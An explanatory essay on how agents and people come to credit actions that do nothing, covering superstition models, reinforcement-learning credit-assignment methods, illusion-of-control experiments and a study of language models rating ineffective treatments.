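Thompson sampling wastes fewer attempts on an action that looks bad, but it estimates that action's success rate less precisely than a fixed test would. It also shifts the mix of actions over time, so in a simple comparison of success rates, changes in the server can look like an effect of restarting.

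### The case for keeping an untested habit

Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, asked when natural selection would favour treating one event as the cause of another. Their condition, in its simplest form, is:

p × b > c

Responding is worthwhile when pb > c, where p is the probability that the two events are really connected, b is the benefit of responding if they are, and c is the loss from responding. Suppose a mouse hears a rustle that has a 2% chance of being a cat. Running away means losing one unit of food, and getting caught would be as bad as losing 100. Since 0.02 × 100 = 2 is more than 1, the mouse should run, even though 49 of every 50 escapes will be unnecessary.

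The same condition can favour a response to something that is never dangerous. Suppose cats cause 4% of rustles in the grass and none in the trees, but the mouse can't tell the two apart. If both are equally common, cats cause 2% of all rustles, so running from every rustle is better than ignoring them all.

Beck and Forstmeier made a related argument about learning in 2007. As Scientific American's *Why Do Superstitions Persist among Seemingly Rational People?* summarises it, any rule for telling patterns from coincidences has to weigh the harm of a false belief against the harm of missing a real cause, such as a poisonous plant. If missing a real cause does 20 times as much harm as believing in a false one, a learner should act on any connection with a probability above 1/21, or about 5%, even though most of the connections it acts on could then be false.

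These arguments assume that all the losses and gains can be measured on one scale, that responding does avert the danger, and that the animal can't find out more first with little risk or effort. A mouse that could glance towards the sound from a safe place might do better than one that always ran. The arguments also justify an action more directly than a belief. McKay and Efferson make this distinction in discussing error management theory, which holds that evolution favours avoiding the more harmful type of error. A mouse that correctly estimated the risk at 2% would also run. A biased belief is useful only if something prevents the animal from forming accurate beliefs and acting on them.

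Even an agent that can experiment may do best not to. Katatrepsis' *Evolution of superstition* (2011) describes a model by Kevin Abbott and Tom Sherratt in which a gambler knows that one arm of a slot machine returns 30 cents for a 25-cent bet, but knows nothing about the other. They defined superstition as choosing the less profitable arm. Suppose the unknown arm has a 10% chance of always returning 50 cents and otherwise always returns 10. Trying it once costs an average of 30 − 14 = 16 cents, and adds an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 cents to each later play. If fewer than eight plays would remain afterwards, the gambler should stay with the familiar arm, even though there is a 10% chance that this choice is superstitious by their definition.

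Some habits also help for reasons people misunderstand. In a 2010 study reported in Scientific American, people given a lucky charm did better at golf and memory games, perhaps because they felt more confident. If that is right, the charm has a positive ΔP despite having no magical power, and a test that ended the owner's belief in it could also remove the benefit.

In the upload example, p is 1 − u and b is Δ × v, so Foster and Kokko's condition holds exactly when the bracket in the break-even condition is positive. An agent can use their condition to decide whether to act this time, given what it knows now. But their condition leaves out the value of what the agent could learn by not acting, which grows with the number of later occasions.

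### How mistakes survive without a test

*Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck* (2011) cites a 1977 finding by the psychologist Peter Killeen that pigeons could judge whether they had caused an outcome about as well as people could. But an agent that avoids an option can't gather the evidence it needs to judge that option. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called one result of this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too.

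If plain retries succeed 70% of the time, two in a row will both fail 9% of the time. If the upload program then goes back to restarting for good, it never corrects its estimate of how often plain retries work, which is now too low. If both had succeeded, the estimate would have been too high, but the program would have made more plain retries and corrected it.

A program can underestimate an option without abandoning it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The true mean payoff is zero. If the first two samples average +1, the ten new samples bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the single new sample brings it up only to −2/3. For normally distributed payoffs with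 a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and the final average is too low 58.7% of the time. The learner averages the results correctly, but bad early results count for more because fewer later samples dilute them.

Bayes' rule removes only part of the problem. In Denrell's model, Bayesian learners who sample more after good results have estimates that are right on average, but most end up with estimates below the mean of their initial beliefs, and a minority end up further above it. The bias disappears if the learner keeps sampling long enough. Denrell and March found that learning more slowly or less precisely also reduces the bias against options that start badly, but makes an agent stay longer with options that really are bad.

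In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested whether people correct a false preference when they are free to choose. Participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents. In the first 16 draws, they saw 12 balls from one bag and 4 from the other, which led them on average to see a connection between bag and colour that didn't exist. They then made 84 choices of their own. Among the 300 people who drew for gains, the false belief had largely faded by the end. Among another 301 who drew to avoid losses, those who lost only a quarter of the time still believed in a contingency between bag and colour of 0.07 on average, compared with 0.01 for those who lost three quarters of the time.

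This suggests that people explore less when things are going well, but the remaining error was small. The evidence for a difference between gains and losses is even weaker. People who often won ended with an average estimate of 0.04, which is not reliably different from 0.07 with samples of this size.

#### Beliefs that confirm themselves

A false belief can last even when an agent updates it correctly. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe that prays before dawn every day because its members think the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as they expect. They could discover the mistake by skipping the prayer once, but they believe that would be the worst thing they could do.

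Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state. The agent's action is the best one according to its beliefs, and the results of that action never change those beliefs. In their model, an action's value includes what it might teach:

value of an action = expected reward now + δ × expected value of the best choice next time, given what the agent has learned

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Members of the tribe expect a reward of 9 on a day when they pray and 0 on a day when they don't. They are certain of their theory, so they expect to learn nothing by skipping a prayer. With δ = 0.9, they value praying every day at 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, and skipping only today's prayer at 0 + 0.9 × 90 = 81.

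Acting on a false belief sometimes reveals that it is false. Halpern and colleagues contrast the tribe with a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect the money, some escaped, and the number of snakes rose, which showed that the governor's theory was wrong. The upload program is closer to the tribe. If it estimates that retries succeed 70% of the time with a restart and 50% without one, it keeps restarting, observes the 70% it predicted, and never tests the 50%.

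An agent who hasn't considered the right explanation can also keep experimenting without learning the truth. In another example, an agent has two actions that both succeed half the time, but she is sure that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%. She doesn't know which is which. Whichever action she repeats succeeds only half the time, which convinces her that the other must be better, so she switches. She keeps changing her mind forever because she never considers that the two might be equally good.

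One remedy is to let the agent suspect that its theory is incomplete. Halpern and colleagues assign each action a probability of producing a surprise, and assign surprises a value. If the tribe valued a surprise at 100 and thought that praying could never bring one, its members would skip a morning only if they put the chance of a surprise above 47%, because 0.47 × 100 + 0.53 × 81 is about 90, the value they expect from praying. Mild doubt isn't enough when they expect to lose so much by skipping.

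Some beliefs survive even though people see the evidence against them. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) gives the example of maternity nurses who believe that more babies arrive at full moon. Suppose that 5% of nights are busy, and that a full moon would raise this to 10% if the belief were true. A busy night at full moon then favours the belief by 2 to 1. A quiet one counts against it by only 0.95/0.90, or 1.06 to 1, so it takes about 13 quiet full moons to cancel out one busy one. A nurse who ignores such weak evidence will become more convinced with every busy full moon, whether or not the moon matters. In Compte's model, looking at the evidence in large batches makes this less likely, because many weak observations can add up to strong evidence.

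### Stakes, repetition, cost and stability

Whether to test depends mostly on how much the action costs and how often the agent will repeat it. With the same 59 plain retries and an error-free test, the break-even condition gives these numbers for the upload program:

| Chance that the restart is useless | Time per restart | Cost of a failed retry | Later failures needed for the test to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
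| 50% | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 59 |
| 10% | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,003 |
| 10% | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 207 |
| 10% | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | about 18,500 |
| 10% | 2 minutes | 5 hours | 15,340 |

A habit that takes little effort and protects against a serious failure can reasonably go untested for a long time. The mouse is an extreme case, because a single failed test could kill it. But high stakes can also favour testing if the action might do harm. Suppose the 10% chance in the second row is a chance that restarting lowers the success rate by 10 points. Each such restart then wastes five minutes instead of two, and the test saves time overall after 366 failures instead of 1,003.

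A test result is useful only while the effect it measured stays the same. At two failures a day, 5,000 failures take nearly seven years, and the software will probably change long before then. If an update alters the effect of a restart every month, the program can't finish a two-month test before the answer changes. It could still explore a little to detect large changes.

A change can also make an abandoned action worth trying again, and people are slow to notice this. In an experiment in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants who saw only the results of their own choices picked the better option 44% of the time after an option improved and 67% after an option got worse. When they could see the results of both options, the figures were 52% and 64%. Missing feedback therefore explains only part of the delay, and an agent that rechecks an abandoned option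 may still be slow to switch back to it.

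## Finding which step of a successful sequence mattered

Many tasks take several actions before a reward comes. Working out which actions contributed to the reward, and by how much, is the problem of credit assignment. Suppose that after a failed upload, the program goes through ten possible repairs, carrying out or skipping each with equal probability, and then retries. Step 4 renews the login token and step 10 restarts the service. The old token has expired, and this time the running service picks up a new one at once, so the retry succeeds if the program renewed the token and fails otherwise. The other nine repairs do nothing. In one run, the program happens to carry out all ten, and the file goes through.

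### Credit by recency

The most common methods divide the credit by time. With discounting, a step's credit for a reward shrinks by a factor γ for every step that separates them. An eligibility trace is a number attached to each action, which jumps to 1 when the agent takes the action and then shrinks by a factor γλ at every later step. When a result is better or worse than the agent predicted, the agent adjusts its estimate for each action in proportion to that action's trace. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, the ten repairs get this credit:

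| Step | Discounting | Eligibility trace | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.05 | none |
| 4 (renew the token) | 0.53 | 0.14 | decides the outcome |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.37 | none |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.72 | none |
| 10 (restart) | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |

The useless restart gets more credit than any other step. With discounting, it gets nearly twice as much as the token, and with the trace, it gets seven times as much.

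*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes time as a reasonable proxy for cause and effect, but only a heuristic. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) treats discounting as a way to reduce noise, since a distant reward depends on many other events. But with discounting, the agent can hardly learn from rewards that come after long delays. With γ = 0.9, an action 50 steps before the reward gets about 0.5% of the credit that the last action gets.

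### What averaging can and cannot fix

Without discounting, a basic policy-gradient method gives all ten repairs the same credit. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a baseline of 0.5 (the average reward), the successful run raises the preference for each repair by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) explained in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such methods make the actions before a reward more likely, whatever their effect.

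Other runs correct the error, as long as the program doesn't always take the same steps together. When the program doesn't renew the token, the upload fails, and the update again raises the preference for renewing it by 0.025. The restart comes before successes and failures equally often, so the preference for it rises in half of the runs and falls in the other half. If the program keeps its policy fixed and averages the updates from 100 runs, the average is still 0.025 for the token but typically within about 0.0025 of zero for the restart.

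Real effects are rarely this clear. If renewing the token raised the success rate only from 65% to 75%, its average update would be 0.0025 per run, with a standard deviation of about 0.023. The program would need about 330 runs before the average was twice its standard error. Discounting would make the token's effect even harder to pick out, because it would shrink the token's update to 53% of its size without reducing the noise in the restart's update.

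*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes crediting actions with whatever reward follows them as *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". This method is right on average but very noisy. In the paper's example, Alice plays football badly in a new town but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. A policy-gradient learner in Alice's place would become more likely to repeat everything she did in the game, including her mistakes. An ordinary baseline doesn't help much, because before the game she had no reason to expect more than an even chance of winning.

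### Removing a step and running again

A more direct method is to go back to the moment before a step, leave the step out, and see what happens. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, writes the effect of an event e in a run τ as:

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ with e removed)

U is the value of the outcome. In the example, removing the token renewal gives 1 − 0 = 1, and removing any other repair gives 1 − 1 = 0. Ten re-runs are therefore enough to identify the repair that mattered, if the program can restore the exact state before each step. A simulator or a test server might allow this, but an agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

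Luck makes single re-runs unreliable. Suppose that even with a valid token, only 70% of retries succeed. If the program re-runs the sequence once without each of the nine useless repairs, about three of the nine re-runs will fail by chance, and there is a 96% chance that at least one useless repair will look essential. The program therefore has to run each test many times. It should also re-run the original sequence unchanged, because it picked that sequence for having succeeded, and the same sequence would succeed again only 70% of the time.

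The result also depends on what replaces the missing step. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) compared an agent's actions with random alternatives and found that the policy could still succeed when random actions replaced those that mattered little. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a clearer example, a small grid world where an agent needs 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When each step is compared with a random move, nearly all get similar credit, because a mistake anywhere would spoil the plan. If the comparison is instead with an agent that already knows how to walk to the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit. In both comparisons, picking up the key gets about as much credit as opening the door, although the door comes five steps later.

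#### Steps that back each other up

Removing one step at a time can miss a cause. Suppose step 6 also renews the token, and either renewal is enough. Removing only step 4 or only step 6 changes nothing, so both get zero credit, even though the upload needed one of them. If the upload needed both, each would get full credit, and the total would be twice the reward.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, avoid both results. They average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added to the sequence. Steps 4 and 6 each get half the credit, whether either one is enough on its own or both are needed, and the credit across all steps always adds up to the total effect.

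Li and colleagues use this rule to train agents. Their method replaces a random subset of a run's actions with new choices from the agent's policy and simulates the result. Wherever the simulated run matches the recorded one, the method reuses the recorded outcome, so that luck the two runs share cancels out.

The researchers compared the new method with ten others in a game of 100 choices. The first choice leads either to a branch where the final choice determines the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Without added noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to rewards of at most 1, the new method succeeded most often.

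In another game, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row to earn the full reward, and could stop at any point for about half the reward or less. Every method started with a recording of one success. The older methods had collapsed by the time the game required 15 choices. The new method kept working in longer games, but only when training also replayed the most important parts of past runs more often. Its success still declined in the longest games, because random replacements almost always break a long chain of correct choices.

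Li and colleagues simulated 16 altered runs for every real one in that game. Their method needed fewer real runs than the others, but not less simulation in total, so its advantage depends on simulated steps using fewer resources than real ones. Both games are far smaller than the tasks language-model agents perform.

### Advantages

An agent can estimate a step's effect without re-running anything if it has learned how good each situation is. The advantage of an action is:

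A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected reward from s under the agent's usual policy. Before step 4, the program succeeds half the time, so V = 0.5. After it renews the token, success is certain, so the advantage of renewing is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. By step 10, V is already 1, and restarting has an advantage of zero.

This works only if the agent's description of the situation includes whatever affects the outcome. If the program's records at step 10 don't show whether it renewed the token, it will use V = 0.5 in every run, and a restart that comes before a success will seem to have helped. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a similar problem with a task in which the first choice determined the final reward but the states in between all looked alike. A learner that relied on value estimates for those states could not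 learn the task properly. Waiting for the actual reward fixed this, but noise in the intermediate rewards then slowed learning.

An advantage also averages over what the agent might do next. In the skill-and-luck game, an agent that chooses at random wins half the time on either branch, so its first choice has an advantage of zero, even in a run where it took the skill branch and then made the winning choice. Li and colleagues count this as a failure to give credit. But the zero is correct in that choosing the skill branch does not raise the agent's expected reward under its present policy.

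### Working backwards from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced, starts from the result. It asks how likely it is that the agent took an action, given what happened later, and compares this with how often the agent takes the action in general. For an outcome z, Bayes' rule gives:

h(a | s, z) / π(a | s) = P(z | s, a) / P(z | s)

On the left, π(a | s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and h(a | s, z) is the probability that it chose a, given that z followed. The right-hand side is how much more likely the action made the outcome. The program renews the token in 50% of all runs but in 100% of successful ones, so the ratio for renewing is 2. It restarts in 50% of both, so the ratio for restarting is 1.

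One version of the method turns the ratio into credit:

credit = (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, z)) × z

Renewing the token gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5, the same as its advantage, and restarting gets 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0. If renewal raised the success rate only from 65% to 75%, the program would have renewed the token in 53.6% of successful runs, and renewal's credit for a success would be 0.067. The calculation doesn't depend on when each step happened.

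In practice, the agent has to train a second model to predict h. Harutyunyan and colleagues did this on three small tasks, with 100 runs of each. In one, the agent could jump straight to a goal or follow a longer chain, and it learned to take the shortcut sooner than a standard policy-gradient learner did. In the task with the delayed effect, when rewards were noisy, predicting actions from later states worked best. Predicting them from the total reward did about as badly as the standard method, because the model first had to learn the distribution of the noise.

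When Alipov and colleagues tried the method on Atari games, which are larger tasks, it barely learned. Until the second model became accurate, the method assigned credit wrongly or not at all, and negative rewards could make the policy collapse onto a single action. They improved it by having the second model start from the agent's current policy and learn only how the outcome should change those probabilities. An action then gets no special credit until there is evidence for it. With this and other changes, the method beat a standard algorithm on many games where credit was hard to assign, as long as the model could estimate h accurately.

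In *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) traced much of the difficulty to the changing policy. The probability h depends on how the agent behaves, so the model is always learning about a policy that the agent has begun to replace. When Schubert supplied the exact probabilities, the method clearly beat the standard method on every task in the thesis.

#### Choosing the outcome

Even exact probabilities can lead to crediting the wrong step if the outcome includes too much detail. Suppose the upload program's final state includes a log of its repairs. If the log lists a restart, the program certainly restarted, so the ratio for restarting is 1/0.5 = 2, the same as for renewing the token. The restart helped cause that exact state, but it didn't help cause the reward. Meulemans and colleagues proved that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, hindsight credit based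 on states is no better than the basic policy gradient.

Their counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA) uses the reward as the outcome instead:

w(s, a, r) = P(a | s, r) / π(a | s) − 1

For a success, w is 1 for renewing the token, −1 for skipping it, and 0 for either choice about the restart. The agent updates the options it didn't take as well as the ones it took. In a task where an agent must pick up a key to open a door later, COCOA kept working as the distance between the key and the door grew, while the older methods got worse. But two different causes can bring rewards of the same size, and the agent then needs a description of what produced the reward to tell them apart.

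Another weakness of COCOA is that it credits immediate rewards to the action just taken, as the basic policy gradient does. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, tested it on a 50-step task in which only the first action mattered and every step but the last brought a random reward. COCOA learned slowly even with exact hindsight probabilities. Applying the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards as well fixed this. In a simple two-action problem, the change cut the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11. Ramesh and colleagues still found standard methods preferable when useful feedback comes soon after an action, which is when recency is a good guide to which action mattered.

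#### Subtracting luck

Schulte and Poupart distinguish asking what an action would do from asking what a different action would have done in a run whose result is already known. To answer the second question, an agent can use what it has since learned about its luck. Mesnard and colleagues include this information in the baseline, the expected result against which the actual result is compared. For example, if Alice learns during a game that her teammate Megan is very good, she can raise her estimate of the team's chance of winning to nearly 1. If the team wins, she then learns almost nothing about her own play from the win.

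The same idea helps the upload program when retries succeed 90% of the time in light traffic and 50% in heavy traffic. If traffic turns out to have been light, a success gets a credit of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 instead of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Across all retries, this lowers the variance of the credit from 0.21 to 0.17.

Mesnard and colleagues also tested their method on another task with a key and a door. Between the key and the door, the agent could collect ten apples, each worth 1 point in some runs and 10 in others. Opening the door earned only 1 point. A standard learner needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, because the varying apple rewards obscured the key's small effect. The new method learned to open the door quickly and consistently. When apples were always worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

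The later information must not reveal the action. If the upload program's baseline uses the valid token, it predicts success with certainty, so renewing the token gets no credit. Mesnard and colleagues trained their model to remove such clues, but some remained. In a simpler task with very little noise, the method did worse than usual because it attributed part of the agent's success to chance.

### Language models

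A language model's answer is a sequence of hundreds or thousands of actions, one for each token. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on whether the final answer was right. If four of eight answers are right, each token in a right answer gets a credit of +1 and each token in a wrong one gets −1. If a right answer contains a passage that needlessly converts the result into other units and back, training makes that passage more likely too.

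Once the model has worked out the right result and will report it whatever it writes next, it earns +1 with or without such a passage, so the credit for the passage cancels out on average. The model can still develop a habit of writing such passages by chance, like the upload program on a day when every retry works. The group average doesn't prevent this, because it measures how often whole answers are right. A baseline measured just before the passage would be 1, so the passage would get no credit.

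Some versions of GRPO also divide an answer's credit by its length, which can systematically favour padding in wrong answers. If a wrong answer gets a total credit of −1, each token gets −1/500 in a 500-token answer, but only −1/1,000 if the model adds 500 useless tokens. Continuing therefore gets a smaller penalty than stopping. In right answers, stopping early gets the larger reward.

A trainer can measure what each passage of an answer contributes by having the model finish the answer from intermediate points. Suppose an answer has ten passages of equal length, and the model finishes it eight times from the beginning and eight times from the end of each passage except the last. If two of the eight continuations that start just before the fourth passage are correct, and seven of the eight that start just after it are, the fourth passage probably helped. This method requires generating as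 much text as 44 more full answers. It is also imprecise, because with a success rate near 50%, the difference between two neighbouring points has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take 200 continuations from each point.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes several systems that apply such tests to agents. C3, which is for groups of agents, holds fixed the conversation before a decision, samples other messages that one agent could have sent, and compares the final results. ErrorProbe saves effort by working backwards from a visible failure to a few suspect steps and checking only those.

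In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), researchers applied the removal test to an agent that searches for documents. They deleted one of the ten documents the agent had found at a given step, replayed the search from there, and repeated this for every document at every step. They attribute any later difference to the missing document alone. This is valid only if the agent would have made the same choices again with the document left in, so an agent that samples its words at random also needs several replays with the document left in for comparison.

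When several language models share a reward, the trainer can test what mattered by removing a whole model instead of a step. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) considers a pair in which one model thinks about a problem and another solves it. The thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the solver gets alone. If the solver would have been right anyway, the thinker gets no credit, whereas a shared reward would have credited both. These rewards can be used in GRPO, but every token the thinker writes still gets the same credit.

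A learned model of outcomes avoids most of the re-running. *TRACER* (2026) trains a controller that decides how much of each tool's information an agent should keep in its context. One reward covers the whole session, so basic policy-gradient training would adjust every decision equally, whichever one caused a failure. *TRACER* instead predicts how much less trouble the agent would have had later if it had kept everything from one tool, and subtracts this from the credit for the space saved. It also divides a fixed part of the penalty equally among the active tools, even if only one was to blame. The equal share doesn't depend on the prediction, which can be wrong about sessions unlike those the model learned from.

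## How people and language models judge an action that seems to work

People often believe that an action works when it does nothing, and psychologists have a standard task for measuring this. On each trial, a participant decides whether to press a button, and a light comes on according to a schedule that doesn't depend on the button. Afterwards, the participant rates how much control the button gave them over the light. The contingency between pressing and the light is zero, so psychologists call a rating above zero an illusion of control. Ratings tend to be higher when the light comes on more often and when the participant presses more often.

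### Rating a button that does nothing

Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, tested 49 psychology students with 50 flashes on a screen. After each flash the screen went dark, and the students could press the space bar to try to bring the flash back. The researchers told them that the next flash would come after one second if they succeeded and after five seconds if they failed. But a fixed sequence set the gaps, and 38 of the 50 (76%) were short. The students pressed on 75% of trials on average. When asked how far the flashes had depended on what they did, on a scale from 0 to 100, they answered 37 on average, although the true value was zero.

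A small part of that 37 could arise without any bias. A student who pressed on three quarters of the trials saw only 12 or 13 gaps without a press, so the share of short gaps after a press would typically be about 14 percentage points higher or lower than without one, just by chance. The scale stopped at zero, so a chance difference in favour of pressing could raise a rating, but one against pressing could not make it negative. If every student had reported exactly the contingency they saw, with zero for a negative one, the average would have been about 6. Some students also pressed on every trial and so, like the upload program, had no evidence about the base rate.

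Students who pressed more often gave higher ratings. This may explain an older finding that people with symptoms of depression are better at noticing when they have no control. Students with more symptoms pressed less, and once the researchers allowed for how often each student pressed, mood no longer predicted the ratings. Students who press less see fewer coincidences. If gaps are short 76% of the time, pressing on 90% of trials produces about 34 presses followed by a quick flash, while pressing on half produces 19.

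But people may press more because they already believe that pressing works. To test this, Blanco and colleagues randomly split 198 internet volunteers into two groups. One group read instructions to press often, and the other read instructions to press on only half of the trials to find out whether they had control. The first group pressed on 65% of trials and gave an average rating of 31, compared with 48% and 26 for the second.

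The difference in ratings is only about one standard error, and the paper reports no direct test of it. Volunteers who pressed more gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.33), but within each group they still chose how often to press, so the correlation may not show an effect of pressing. The random instructions can serve as an instrumental variable. Dividing the 4.5-point difference in ratings by the 0.17 difference in pressing suggests that going from never pressing to always pressing would raise a rating by about 26 points, with a standard error about as large. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that acting more strengthens the illusion. Mood predicted neither pressing nor ratings in this experiment. That is expected if mood affects ratings only through pressing, but mood's link with the students' ratings was already uncertain.

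In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, Orgaz, Estévez and Matute (2013) asked people to treat 100 fictitious patients, 80% of whom recovered whether or not they got the drug. People who gave the drug more often tended to rate it as more effective (a correlation of 0.42). The average rating was 57 out of 100 among ordinary internet users and 71 among people in treatment for problem gambling. Both groups gave the drug to about 60% of patients, so how often they gave it can't explain the gamblers' stronger illusion.

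The evidence about how often the outcome occurs is better, because experimenters can set that frequency themselves. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020) had 70 adults try to light a bulb by choosing between two buttons. The bulb lit on 30%, 50% or 70% of trials, whichever button they chose, and perceived control rose by about 12 points with each increase. Chow and colleagues found the same pattern with a fictitious drug when either 20% or 80% of patients recovered. On their scale from −100, for a harmful drug, to 100, the average rating in one experiment was 7 when 20% recovered and 19 when 80% did. Because the scale included negative ratings, chance differences could lower ratings as easily as raise them.

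An illusion of control can also keep people at a task. Studer and colleagues next had the bulb light on half of the trials for everybody. They paid participants each time it lit, steadily reducing the payment from 10 cents to 1. People could stop whenever they wanted, up to a limit of 200 trials. Those who had earlier seen the bulb light 30% of the time completed 148 trials on average, compared with 169 for those who had seen it light 70% of the time. People who felt more in control went on longer. In another experiment, 99 men competed against a fictitious opponent in a rigged game with an entry fee. Those with a more successful history stayed in for about 18 more rounds, but their ratings of control did not explain the difference. They may instead have expected their good luck to continue.

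### Sensitivity to real and accidental patterns

*Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020) argues that people can have illusions of control because they are good at detecting contingencies, including accidental ones. In the experiment, 48 adults moved one hand in a circle, hidden from view, while watching a dot on a screen. On half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and on the other half it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and on 36% of those where they didn't. They made more false claims when the replayed movement happened to resemble their current one.

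Yon and colleagues then compared two models of how participants decided. A model that used only the match between hand and dot explained 66.5% of the variation in how strongly participants leaned towards claiming control. Adding a general leaning, independent of the match, raised this only to 66.9%. A separate simulation supported the match-only model less strongly. It predicted answers from each participant's response to the match, but produced an overall leaning towards control only about a third as strong as the real one.

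People rating how well a button or drug works also respond to chance differences in outcomes. Chow and colleagues let participants choose which patients to treat, so the recovery rates they saw with and without the drug differed slightly by chance. Ratings followed these differences, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.29 in two experiments. But participants who gave the drug more often also rated it higher, even after controlling for the differences they had seen. Chance differences therefore explain some of the illusion that the drug works, and giving the drug frequently seems to add to it.

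Prior beliefs may contribute too. Most people expect a drug to do something, and a high recovery rate gives them little chance to learn otherwise, because a drug can only help patients who would not have recovered anyway. Out of 40 patients, it could help about eight if 80% recover without it, and 32 if 20% do. Chow and colleagues suggest that with so little evidence, people fall back on what they already believed. On this view, a positive rating for a useless drug is partly a reasonable guess, though it would be less useful to someone who could have learned more by treating fewer patients.

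### Language models reading a record

A language model can receive the whole record at once, which removes the need to remember each trial. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, showing who took a treatment and who recovered. In every list the contingency was meant to be zero. The researchers asked three models to rate the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective", and to reply with a number only. Each model rated each list ten times:

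| Model | Average rating | Share of zero ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Knowledge of real medicines doesn't explain the models' high ratings. Some lists concerned paracetamol and fever, where this knowledge would justify a high rating, but the models rated treatments with invented names at least as highly. The results hardly changed when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' answers.

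The scale had no option for saying that the evidence was insufficient, which was often the case. In the example printed in the paper, 13 of 26 treated patients recovered, as did 3 of 6 untreated ones. Both rates are 50% (the paper's summary mistakenly gives 80%), but with only six untreated patients, the margin of error on the difference is about 44 percentage points either way. The list therefore doesn't show that the treatment was useless, but a rating of 76 is far higher than it supports.

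All three models date from 2024, and they could answer only with a number, so they couldn't write out the calculation, which needs just two fractions. Carro and colleagues suggest letting models reason first and varying the true contingency to see whether the ratings follow it. They note that models might avoid the ends of any scale, which would raise every rating for an ineffective treatment. The study also had no human comparison group. Ordinary users in the drug experiment by Orgaz and colleagues gave a rating of 57, but they treated patients one at a time, so their rating doesn't show whether the models did better or worse than people.

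### Choosing what to test

In most of these tasks, people could have judged more accurately by collecting a more balanced set of trials. They seem to choose a test based on whether they liked the last result. Tschirgi (1980), in *Sensible Reasoning*, gave children and adults stories, including one in which a cook changes the fat and flour in a cake, uses honey instead of sugar, and suspects that the honey made the difference. For the next cake, people tended to keep the honey and change something else if the first cake was good, but to replace only the honey if it was bad.

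A cook who replaces only the honey in a good cake is using Mill's Method of Difference to test whether the honey mattered. Keeping the honey avoids the risk of a worse cake, but another good cake could mean either that honey matters or that the cook's cakes usually turn out well. An upload program that likewise kept whatever it did before a success would try a plain retry less often when the base rate of success was higher, although a high base rate is what it needs to detect.

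Rewards can make this habit stronger. In *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy* (1982), the psychologist Barry Schwartz had people use two buttons to move a light from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner. Any of the 70 sequences with four presses of each button worked. People who earned a reward for each success settled into repeating one or a few of these sequences, which kept earning rewards but gave them no information about the others. When later asked to discover the rule behind the rewards, they did worse than newcomers.

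#### The 2-4-6 task

In the best-known study of how people test their ideas, from 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. He asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three, and answered yes or no to each. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A participant who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear yes, as they will for every other set that fits the guess. They can discover the mistake only by trying a set that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, and hearing yes again.

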